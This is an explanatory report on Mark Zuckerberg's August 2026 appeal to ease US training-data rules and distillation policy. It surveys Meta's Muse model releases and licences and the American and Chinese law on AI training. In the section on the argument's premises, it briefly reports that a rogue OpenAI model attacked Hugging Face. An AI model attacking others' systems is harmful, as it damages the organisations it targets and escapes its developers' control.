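# Zuckerberg's August 2026 appeal to Washington on training data and distillation

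## What Zuckerberg asked for, and why in August 2026

On 10 August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay about artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with jobs, safety, data centres and the personal assistants that Meta wants to give everyone, but in one short passage Zuckerberg appeals to Washington. He wants the government to loosen restrictions on the data American developers use to train AI models and to rethink its policy on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He argues that without such changes the United States will not lead in models that anyone can download and run, a field in which Chinese companies were ahead that summer.

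Zuckerberg's essay came out on the same day that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a home computer with a single graphics card. Meta chose the Apache 2.0 licence, under which anyone may use, change and redistribute the model, for profit or not, according to *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a post by Hugging Face, which hosts the model. Meta also promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, a much stronger model that it had so far offered only through its own services. The essay is vaguer, saying that Meta "will resume releasing some open source models soon". Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, specified Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) put the release "in the next few weeks".

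### What "open" means

A trained model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The model learns them in training, and they determine how it responds to what a user types. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion of them. Training data are the text, images, code and other material the model learns from.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it. The developer usually keeps the training data private, and often the training code too. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's products or programming interface. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*).

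Open source is a stricter term than open weight. Open-source software comes with its source code, and anyone may use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Apache 2.0 is an open-source licence. But a model whose weights are released under such a licence still isn't open source in the strict sense if the developer withholds the code and data others would need to rebuild it. Some open-weight models also carry licences that restrict who may use them and for what. Zuckerberg uses "open source" loosely throughout, for any model with public weights.

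### The passage on open models

The passage stands under the heading "Ensuring American Leadership". It runs to twelve sentences, about 250 words in an essay of some 6,500.

Just before this appeal, Zuckerberg describes AI as perhaps the most competitive industry in history, where rivals copy each innovation within months. He says this makes even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", and that policy should speed up American labs and slow down foreign ones. He wants the government to keep its export controls on chips, which he credits with slowing foreign labs. In the sentences that follow, he objects to limits on what Americans may train on, learn from and download, not to holding competitors back in general.

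Zuckerberg wants the US and its allies to "lead the open source AI ecosystem" because he expects open models to make up "a large percent of global AI use", though he gives no figure. He writes that foreign laboratories have "several advantages" but gives only one cause, which is that American laboratories must "comply with many additional restrictions on training data". He therefore argues that "US policy must reduce this additional friction" if American open models are to lead over time.

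Zuckerberg does not think that "restricting access to foreign open source models" would work. He says American models should become the best in the world, which requires the government to remove the hurdles in their way. He argues that keeping people from the leading open models, "wherever they come from", would leave them with worse AI and would "centralize AI", by which he means concentrate it in a few hands.

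The remaining five sentences are about distillation. Zuckerberg writes that to lead, the country must "rethink our policies in several areas, including distillation and data use in training". He argues that models learning from other models is part of how the open ecosystem works, and writes, "All AI models are derived from human knowledge." While "some have tried to frame distillation as harmful", he wants to defend the general rule that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He adds that the world already follows this rule and that Americans cannot lead if they restrict themselves in this area.

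That makes three requests:

- less friction on training data for American developers;
- a new policy on distillation;
- no restriction on access to foreign open models.

Zuckerberg makes these requests without naming a statute, agency, court case or draft text. The word "copyright" does not appear anywhere in the essay, and the only agency he mentions is the Food and Drug Administration, which he wants to approve new treatments faster. He does not say whether the "additional restrictions" are copyright rules, privacy rules, state laws or something else. The request on distillation is even less clear. It could be aimed at the White House, which uses the term "adversarial distillation" for covert, large-scale distillation, at the terms of service with which AI companies forbid customers to train rival models on their outputs, or at laws that Congress might pass. He is more specific elsewhere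 in the essay, where he proposes that the leading laboratories give the government their unfinished models, saved partway through training, along with engineers to help it secure critical systems.

The principle about learning is also in tension with his remarks on the two-month lead, because distillation is one way rivals copy. If anyone may learn from anything they can observe, a laboratory in Beijing may learn from an American model, and the passage doesn't limit this freedom to Americans. Zuckerberg might reply that American open models would gain more from it than foreign ones, or that nobody can stop the foreign laboratories anyway, but he makes neither argument.

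### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, and with the unstated steps filled in, the case looks like this:

1. Open models will carry a large share of the world's AI use, so the US and its allies should lead in them.
2. American developers work under more restrictions on training data than foreign developers do.
3. Those restrictions help to keep American open models behind foreign ones, and easing them would let the American models lead.
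4. Open models improve by learning from other models, so limits on distillation would hold American open models back.
5. People may learn from anything they can observe, and distillation is learning of this kind.
6. Restricting foreign open models would give Americans worse AI and concentrate control over it, without making American models any better.

The request on training data needs premises 1, 2 and 3. Premise 3 is the hardest to establish, since the restrictions could be real and still have little to do with who is ahead. The request for a new distillation policy needs premises 4 and 5. Measuring how much a developer gains by distilling could support or undermine premise 4, which is an engineering claim. Premise 5 is about what people are entitled to do, so it could be true even if distillation were worth very little. The request for access to foreign models depends mostly on premise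 6, so a person could accept it and reject the other two.

An incident reported in July 2026 illustrates premise 6. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), Hugging Face announced that it had used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against an attack by a rogue OpenAI model, because closed models come with restrictions on cybersecurity work. Zuckerberg cites the incident in his section on security, though he refers only to "widely available open models" and doesn't mention that the model was Chinese. This is a single case, but it shows what a company can lose if it has only closed models to use, and that the open model it turns to may well be foreign.

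### Why August

Meta had been the best-known American publisher of open models. It launched its Llama family in February 2023, and outside developers built on it widely. It then reorganised its AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose first model, Muse Spark, came out closed on 8 April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described a clean break with Llama, which had had a middling reception. Muse Spark was Meta's first model in a year. *Life After Llama*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reported that it did well on some health and multimodal tests but poorly on coding and on agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools. Zuckerberg promised at the time that open models would follow within the Muse family, but none did for four months.

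The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. By the day of the essay, BNN Bloomberg was listing it with two other Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash, among open models whose performance rivalled the top American systems. Open models usually cost less to use than the leading closed ones, and American businesses had begun to worry about their AI bills.

Constellation Research noted that some politicians were talking about banning open models. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation and Chinese open models, while a group of AI figures had argued in a July letter that open weights were central to American leadership.

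Zuckerberg had been preparing for the appeal for weeks. In July he wrote an opinion piece on the same themes for the *Wall Street Journal*. On 23 July he launched an advertising campaign under the slogan "the future is for everyone", which Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* describes as a deliberate contrast with the gloomier forecasts of Meta's competitors. But he had no recent open model from Meta to cite. The company's last one was more than a year old, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Glimmer gave him one to cite, and it was also an example of distillation, since Meta had trained it on the outputs of Muse Spark. However, Meta owns both models and needed nobody's permission, while the dispute in Washington is about distilling models that belong to others.

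### What Meta released afterwards

Meta released the promised weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October, later than it had suggested and a little over nine weeks after the essay, under the name Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta engineers, makes clear that this is the promised model. The engineers had given it extra safety training so that it would resist misuse when people run it without the safeguards around Meta's products. It is far larger than Glimmer, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time.

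| Date (2026) | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | closed |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | closed |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | closed at launch |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | open, Apache 2.0 |
| October | Muse Wonder | closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open (version 1.2 with more safety training) | open, Muse Model License |

The July and August dates for Muse Spark come from the developer site Tenten. Based on those dates, Meta launched version 1.2 as a closed model and five days later promised to release its weights.

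The release bears on premise 3. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin. Together with Beam, which the American company Reflection had just announced, it roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without those two models, he counted more than twenty Chinese open models ahead of the best Western one. Yet Meta had finished Muse Spark 1.2 before Zuckerberg published his essay, under the rules he complains about. Some of the American deficit in August therefore existed because Meta had not released the weights of a competitive model it already had. Zuckerberg can fairly apply his argument to the rest of the deficit, because Lambert still placed Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3, which was three months old by then.

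Meta has not returned to publishing its best models. A few days before Muse Spark Open, it launched a more capable model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported from Bloomberg that Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. This is consistent with Zuckerberg's essay, where he promised only "some" open models. It fits less easily with his warning there that laboratories training powerful models and keeping them for themselves would be "the most dangerous scenario", though that warning concerned models the public cannot use at all, and a company can sell access to a model without publishing its weights.

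Muse Spark Open is also not open source in the strict sense. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) refers to "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". According to Lambert, the licence requires products that use the model to display the words "Built with Muse" and users to accept a list of permitted uses. Companies above a revenue threshold, which he reads as $20 million a month across the whole business, need a separate agreement with Meta before they can deploy the model, although internal research and internal applications are free.

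Chinese developers had adopted similar licence terms before Meta did. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months must reach an agreement with Moonshot. Alibaba sets its own threshold for Qwen3.8-Max but releases a smaller Qwen model under Apache 2.0. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026; roughly, "Open models no longer want everyone to use them for free") describes these terms. Like Alibaba, Meta offers a small model for free and places conditions on its flagship.

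Two months after Zuckerberg defended the freedom to learn from anything one can observe, Meta attached conditions to learning from its own model, Muse Spark Open. These conditions matter more for the appeal than the licence's other terms. Lambert reads them as covering the model's outputs and anything derived from them, so developers cannot be sure they have the right to train another model on those outputs. No court has yet interpreted the licence, and Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

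## The rules on training data that American developers face

Zuckerberg did not specify which "additional restrictions on training data" he meant. They could be copyright, the contracts and website terms that govern access to data, privacy law, or the state laws that make developers disclose what they trained on. These rules are "additional" only if they bind American developers and not foreign ones, which is less common than he implies in the essay. Copyright comes closest, because the US Copyright Act covers copying done in the United States, so a laboratory that assembles its training data in Hangzhou is mostly outside it. American developers also face more lawsuits over copyright than over any of the other rules.

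### Copyright and fair use

Copyright gives the owner of a book, article, song or program the exclusive right to copy it, with exceptions. A developer copies a work several times on the way to a trained model: when it downloads or scans the work, when it stores and cleans the text, and again when it feeds the text to the model. No federal statute specifically permits or forbids this. American developers rely on fair use, a general defence in section 107 of the Copyright Act, and they carry the burden of proving it. A judge weighs four factors:

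1. the purpose of the copying, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original;
2. the nature of the work, since a novel gets more protection than a table of facts;
3. how much of the work the defendant copied;
4. the effect of the copying on the market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the fair use factors together rather than simply counting them. In the AI cases, the parties mostly dispute purpose and market effect, because models train on whole works and copyright clearly protects novels and journalism.

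Courts also judge how a developer acquired a copy separately from how it used the copy, since each act of copying needs its own justification. If a company downloads a pirated novel and later trains a model on it, a judge can find that the training was fair use but the download was unlawful.

### Bought books and pirated books

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court for northern California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. *Major Publishers Challenge AI Training Practices in Landmark Copyright Suit Against Meta* (Batliner, 2026) quotes his description of the training as "spectacularly" transformative. Anthropic had bought millions of print books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. Alsup also allowed the scanning, because it only replaced a paper copy Anthropic owned with a digital one. He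 did not allow the permanent library of more than seven million copies that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate collections, often called shadow libraries, and kept whether or not it meant to train on them.

That left a jury to decide what Anthropic owed for the pirated files. In September 2025 the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. The number of books is far below seven million because many files were duplicates and because the settlement covered only books whose owners had registered them with the Copyright Office in time. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but not its models. The settlement meant no appeals court would review Alsup's reasoning.

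If other judges follow Alsup, American developers will be allowed to train on any book they can buy. They would have to pay for a used copy and the scanning, which a large company can afford. Meta may already have done this. In October 2026, 231 authors sued the company in four parallel cases, and they allege that in 2025 it ran a "Project Vellum" that bought and scanned print books to train Muse Spark, according to PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026), a post on a site that tracks these cases for authors. No court has tested the allegation. One reason to buy print books is that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids breaking the encryption on an e-book, even one the developer has paid for.

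### Market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over the training of Llama on pirated copies of their books. Meta won, but Chhabria's reasoning should reassure developers much less than Alsup's. Chhabria agreed that the use was highly transformative, but he gave most weight to its effect on the market and wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

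Chhabria's concern was market dilution. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of romance novels. The model doesn't reproduce any of them, but its users can produce new romances in minutes at almost no cost. Readers buy some of these instead of novels written by people, so the market for the originals shrinks. Chhabria thought this could count as harm under the fourth factor and could often decide a case.

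The thirteen authors barely argued dilution. They argued instead that Llama could repeat their text, but nobody had got it to produce more than fifty words from any of their books. They also claimed to have lost the licence fees Meta would otherwise have paid them. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because every fair use deprives an owner of a fee they might have charged. On dilution, Batliner quotes him as saying they "presented no meaningful evidence". Chhabria added that plaintiffs with better evidence might win.

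A serious objection to the dilution theory is that copyright protects an author's expression and has never protected authors from competitors who copy none of it. Alsup had dismissed a similar complaint by comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competing authors. The Justice Department has since called dilution "deeply flawed" in a court filing, according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). Chhabria's answer to Alsup was that a class of schoolchildren can't write countless competing books, whereas one person with a model might. Section 107 also refers to the effect of "the use" on the market, and it does not limit that effect to sales lost to copies. To decide whether dilution is happening, a court would need sales evidence that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs did not bring.

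The two judges also differ on piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their purpose, which was training, so the source of the books did not by itself defeat fair use. He left open the claim that Meta had also distributed books. Meta had used BitTorrent, where people who download a file normally also upload pieces of it to others. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense* that Meta argues any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, and that torrenting was the only way to get one of the collections in bulk.

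*Kadrey* was still pending in late 2026. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reported that the authors asked Chhabria in June for permission to appeal his fair use ruling. They told him that judges had already reached different results on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

### The first ruling from an appeals court

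On 29 September 2026, seven weeks after Zuckerberg's essay, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. The case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, concerns Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross, a startup, trained a rival search tool on memos that another company had written using those headnotes. In 2025 the trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes at issue and left the rest for trial. According to the ABA Journal, Ross's commercial purpose and its intent to compete with Westlaw counted most against fair use.

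The Third Circuit upheld that result in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough to be protected, and Ross had used them for a very similar purpose to become a direct competitor.

The ruling's reach is in dispute. The judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed what set Ross apart from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Its system generated no text, it trained on fairly uncreative summaries, and it competed more directly with the owner of the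 material. These differences don't all favour the big developers. Ross lost even though the legal summaries it copied were less creative than novels. But a chatbot doesn't substitute for a novel the way one legal search engine substitutes for another.

The same court had been more favorable to copying in April 2026, when it held in *ASTM v. UpCodes* that a website was probably making fair use of technical standards by republishing them word for word. The court reasoned that the standards had become part of building codes and that the site was telling people what the law is. Sterne Kessler, a law firm, notes that the owner of the standards had failed to prove that the site took its market. The two decisions suggest that the court gives more weight to competition than to the amount of text copied. That is roughly Chhabria's view too, though neither decision adopts his dilution theory.

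Interest groups read *Ross* according to their side. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use and argued that the judges had misapplied merger, the doctrine that an author cannot own the only practical way of stating an idea. Judges in California and New York, where the largest cases are, don't have to follow the Third Circuit. But the circuit includes Delaware, where many technology companies are incorporated, so rights holders can often choose to sue there.

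The next important ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling about a dozen combined suits against OpenAI, including those of the *New York Times* and the Authors Guild. In September both sides asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and on 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). OpenAI argues that its models learn from works and don't reproduce them. The publishers reply that unlicensed copying has produced products that compete with their work.

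### The publishers' suit against Meta and Zuckerberg

On 5 May 2026, three months before the essay, the publishers Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette, Macmillan and McGraw Hill and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta over Llama, naming Zuckerberg personally as a defendant. They accuse Meta of torrenting millions of books and journal articles and of downloading "unauthorized web scrapes of virtually the entire internet", as quoted from the complaint in MLex's *Meta, Zuckerberg face copyright claims from major publishers for AI development* (2026). According to Batliner, the publishers say that Meta pirated more than 267 terabytes of material, hid its internet addresses while downloading, removed copyright notices from the works, and abandoned licensing talks with publishers at Zuckerberg's direction.

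They allege in their complaint, quoted by Fortune (2026), that Zuckerberg "personally authorized and actively encouraged the infringement". The allegation has some earlier support. In court papers unsealed in January 2025, the *Kadrey* plaintiffs quoted an internal Meta note recording that the AI team had approval to use LibGen, a shadow library, after "escalation to MZ".

In *Kadrey*, which concerns the same kind of downloading, Meta argues that the training was fair use and that obtaining the books was part of it. Meta also tried to keep Zuckerberg from having to testify. A federal judge in California refused, agreeing with publishers and authors that he has first-hand knowledge of the decisions, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Suits*. On 19 October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download or torrent from LibGen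 and Anna's Archive, another shadow library. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it later deleted, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026).

The publishers filed in New York, but the case has moved to California. On 22 October Chhabria found it related to *Kadrey*, so he will probably hear it, and he has set the first trial against Meta for 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026). Chhabria has already declined to treat pirated downloads as ruling out fair use, which helps Meta. But the publishers have built their complaint around the evidence he found missing in *Kadrey*. They say Llama produces whole scientific papers, replacement textbook chapters and study guides that substitute for their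 own. They also claim lost licensing revenue, but on that claim they will have to overcome his circularity argument.

Zuckerberg was a defendant in a training-data case when he asked Washington to ease the rules on training data, and his essay does not mention the case. It is unclear how much a policy change would help him in court. A new exception for training would normally apply only to later conduct, so it would not excuse downloads Meta made years ago unless Congress made it retroactive. It could still help Meta with every model it trains afterwards.

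### What a lawsuit could cost

Copyright owners who registered their works in time can ask for statutory damages without proving what they lost. A court can ordinarily award $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, however many copies the defendant made, and up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. The higher maximum is one reason the publishers stress the hidden addresses and the missing copyright notices.

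| Award per work | 100,000 works | 482,000 works, as in *Bartz* |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $75 million | $360 million |
| $3,000, about the *Bartz* rate | $300 million | about $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $3 billion | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $15 billion | $72 billion |

The same 100,000 books could therefore cost a developer $75 million or $15 billion. A range that wide pushes defendants to settle. A company that sees a 5% chance of paying the maximum on 100,000 works, and otherwise expects to pay nothing, has an expected loss of $750 million, two and a half times what it would pay at the *Bartz* rate. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion even though it had won on training itself.

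But developers risk large damages mostly over books, journals, newspapers and music. Few people register their forum posts, blogs or product reviews, and without timely registration an owner has to prove actual losses or the infringer's profits, which would usually be tiny for a single web page.

### Contracts and website terms

Website owners often forbid automated collection in their terms of service. These terms can bind visitors who agree to them, usually by opening an account, but are much harder to enforce against someone who reads public pages without logging in. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* in 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public pages probably does not violate the federal anti-hacking law. The trial court later found that hiQ had still broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

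Meta has itself sued a bulk collector of web data, Bright Data, for scraping Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 the judge ruled against Meta on its contract claim because its terms did not cover collecting public data while logged out. A few months later Alsup dismissed a similar suit by X, partly on the ground that a website can't use its terms to create a private copyright system over posts its users own.

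Where terms do bind, the result is often a negotiation. Reddit has sold access to its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, and has sued Anthropic, which it accuses of taking them without a deal. A foreign developer that accepts the same terms is equally bound, though an American company may find it hard to enforce a judgment abroad. Contract rules also protect Meta, which holds a huge store of posts behind logins that its competitors can't freely collect. (AI companies' terms against training on their models' outputs are contracts too, and belong to the dispute over distillation.)

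### Privacy law

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and state privacy laws do not cover most public web text. California's privacy act, the best known of them, lets residents ask businesses to delete personal information but excludes much of what people have made public. Stricter rules apply to some data. Companies need parents' consent to collect personal information online from children under 13, and Illinois and Texas restrict the collection of face scans and other biometric data. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle claims that it had captured people's facial data without consent.

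The Federal Trade Commission can also require a company to delete models built on data it obtained improperly. It did this in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition.

These rules can be expensive to follow, but they account for little of the "additional" burden Zuckerberg describes, because European privacy law is generally stricter than American law and foreign companies that collect data from American children must follow the American rules too. The privacy rules matter most for a company like Meta that wants to train on its own users' photos and messages, and much less for a laboratory that trains on public text.

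### State disclosure laws

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers that offer generative AI systems to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must include where the data came from, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. It does not ban the use of any data and requires only the summary, so the direct cost of complying is small. xAI challenged the law in federal court in December 2025, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets.

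AB 412, a bill that the California Assembly passed in 2025, would go further and require a developer to tell copyright owners, if they ask, whether it used their registered works in training. Critics worry that small developers may not know whose works are in a collection scraped from billions of pages.

Both measures matter mainly because of copyright. Disclosure makes lawsuits easier to bring, since an author can hardly sue without knowing whether a developer used their book. Neither measure legally singles out American companies. A Chinese developer offering a model in California has the same duty to disclose, though California can put more pressure on a company with offices and assets in the state.

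### Why open weights can raise the exposure

The rules above apply to both open and closed models, and Zuckerberg's argument is about open ones. There are some reasons to think that publishing the weights worsens a developer's position.

Evidence of memorisation is easier to get from open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can compute exactly how likely a model is to continue a passage word for word. Closed providers usually reveal far less. Cooper and colleagues (2025) used this method on Meta's models, among others, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, but that the largest models had memorised little of most books. Researchers have since extracted long passages from closed models too, so the difference in available evidence is one of degree.

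A closed developer can also put a filter between the model and the user. Alsup noted that Anthropic had done so and that the authors did not claim any infringing text had reached users. People who download a model's weights can run the model without one.

The greatest difference between open and closed models is that a developer can't recall weights it has released. If a court found a closed model unlawful, the developer could withdraw or retrain it, but thousands of people may already hold copies of an open one. Courts haven't settled whether weights can themselves be infringing copies of the works a model memorised, but in 2024 a California judge let artists pursue that theory over Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights. If the theory succeeded, every download could count as distribution of the works. The publishers suing Meta want the court to order the destruction of infringing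 copies, and nobody could fully carry out such an order for a model the public has downloaded.

Licences are also harder to afford for a developer that gives its model away. A closed developer can pay publishers from its subscription revenue or pay them a fee for each use. An open developer earns nothing when other companies run its model and can't count the uses, so it would have to pay a lump sum in advance. This could be a real obstacle for a university or a startup, but it is a weak excuse for Meta, which has a huge advertising business and now requires large companies to reach an agreement before they deploy Muse Spark Open.

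### Who could change which rule

Congress could change nearly all of these rules for the future. It could add an exception for AI training to the Copyright Act, lower statutory damages, override state disclosure laws or pass a national privacy statute.

Federal agencies can do much less. The Federal Trade Commission can revise its rules on children's data and decide which companies to pursue. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks in a review held every three years, next due in 2027. An exemption for commercial AI training would let developers buy e-books instead of having to scan printed books. No agency can decide what fair use means. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) describes how the Justice Department told Stein in September that training on copyrighted works is generally fair use, but Stein is free to disagree.

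Unless Congress acts, only the courts can settle whether training is fair use, whether dilution counts as market harm, and how far website terms bind people who never agreed to them. The courts will also have to decide what developers owe for copying they have already done. The White House can therefore offer Zuckerberg little on copyright beyond legal briefs and support for a bill.

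## Whether those rules put American open models behind foreign ones

Zuckerberg's request on training data depends on two claims. The first is that foreign developers work under fewer data rules than American developers do, and the second is that this difference helps put their open models ahead. In his essay for Meta, he treats the second as following from the first. But the claims need separate tests, because a country can have very loose data rules and no leading model, as Japan does. "Foreign" here mostly means Chinese, since the open models ahead of American ones come from Chinese companies.

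### Chinese law on paper

On paper, China's data rules are in several ways stricter than America's. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require anyone who offers such a service to the public in China to train on lawfully obtained data, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. No US federal statute spells out such duties for AI training. The Measures don't apply to developers that offer no service to the public in China, but the main Chinese laboratories all run chatbots there.

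A 2024 Chinese technical standard, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, sets the specific requirements. Before collecting data from a source, a developer must sample it and reject it if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. After collection, staff must check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% of them must pass. "Illegal or harmful" includes political content that the state forbids, so Chinese developers, unlike American ones, must censor their training data.

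Copyright is less clear. China's copyright statute lists the permitted uses of a work, and training isn't on the list. In *AI 纠纷解决（二）* (roughly, "Resolving AI disputes, part two"), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026) warn that loading and storing works for training may very well infringe the right of reproduction. They add that mass scraping a public platform can count as unfair competition if it substitutes for the platform's own service.

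On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published 24 articles of guidance for judges in AI disputes, but declined to settle whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without a licence. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, told reporters that opinions on unlicensed training had differed too widely during drafting, according to Beijing Youth Daily. An Ranran (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (roughly, "Top court sets rules for AI intellectual property cases; experts explain"), reported the arguments on both sides from the court's own commentary. American judges have heard nearly all of them too. Supporters of an exemption said that training resembles human learning and rarely reproduces the works, and that asking millions of scattered owners for permission would cost too much. Opponents replied that models sometimes do reproduce works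 or compete with them, that commercial and non-commercial training deserve different treatment, and that the statute does not allow such an exemption.

The court did settle some related points. A developer who denies infringement in a case about a model's output must produce evidence of where the training data came from and how the model was trained. American plaintiffs get similar evidence through discovery, the exchange of documents before trial, but Chinese procedure has nothing as broad, so the new rule could matter a good deal. The court also said that if someone uses a free open-source code module to infringe, judges may excuse a publisher who disclosed the module's risks. This helps open developers in particular, but it wouldn't excuse their own unlawful copying during training.

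The court said developers may generally train on lawfully public personal information, within reason, unless the person has objected. Intellectual property lawyer You Yunting (2026) points out in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子* (roughly, "The top court's new AI rules open a gap for model training") that this largely repeats the existing privacy statute. You Yunting thinks faces and voices remain a problem because the statute demands separate consent for sensitive data. The lawyer also expects developers to keep their training data secret. Even so, China has a national privacy law that applies to public web text, which the United States lacks.

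### What happens in practice

Chinese judges have been fairly lenient about training itself. In the best-known case, a company with rights to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, sued an image platform in Hangzhou whose users had uploaded pictures of him to train small add-on models to draw him. CMS, an international law firm, reports that the court preferred a lenient standard for data input and training, and a stricter one for what the model produces. The platform lost because of its users' images and had to pay 30,000 yuan, roughly $4,000. But according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), the court treated the training as fair use and refused to order the deletion of the training data. An article in the *Journal of Shandong University of Science and Technology* (2025) contrasts this with the American ruling for Westlaw against Ross, where the trial judge ruled the opposite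 way.

A Shanghai court was stricter with an individual in *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, decided in November 2025. It found that a user named Li had infringed copyright by training and publishing an add-on model of Medusa, a character from a Chinese animated series. In May 2026 a Shanghai court upheld a finding of this kind against a user and cleared the platform's operator, according to MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026). The Hangzhou and Shanghai cases are about small models built to draw one character, so they are weak evidence of how a Chinese judge would treat a company that had trained a general model on millions of books.

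Chinese lawyers don't regard the legality of unlicensed training as settled. MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* describes a leading scholar's argument that most AI training in China fails the legal test for fair use, although developers increasingly rely on that defence. In November, Cai and Qiu (2026) still treated the question as open in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (roughly, "A Chinese-law compliance checklist for AI model trainers").

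The clearest advantage for Chinese developers is that infringement costs them little. Chinese courts can award statutory damages of up to 5 million yuan, around $700,000, when copyright owners can't prove their losses or the infringer's profits. The awards in the early AI cases were tiny. China also has no close equivalent of the American class action, in which a few authors can sue on behalf of hundreds of thousands. Chinese authors probably couldn't have obtained anything like the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid.

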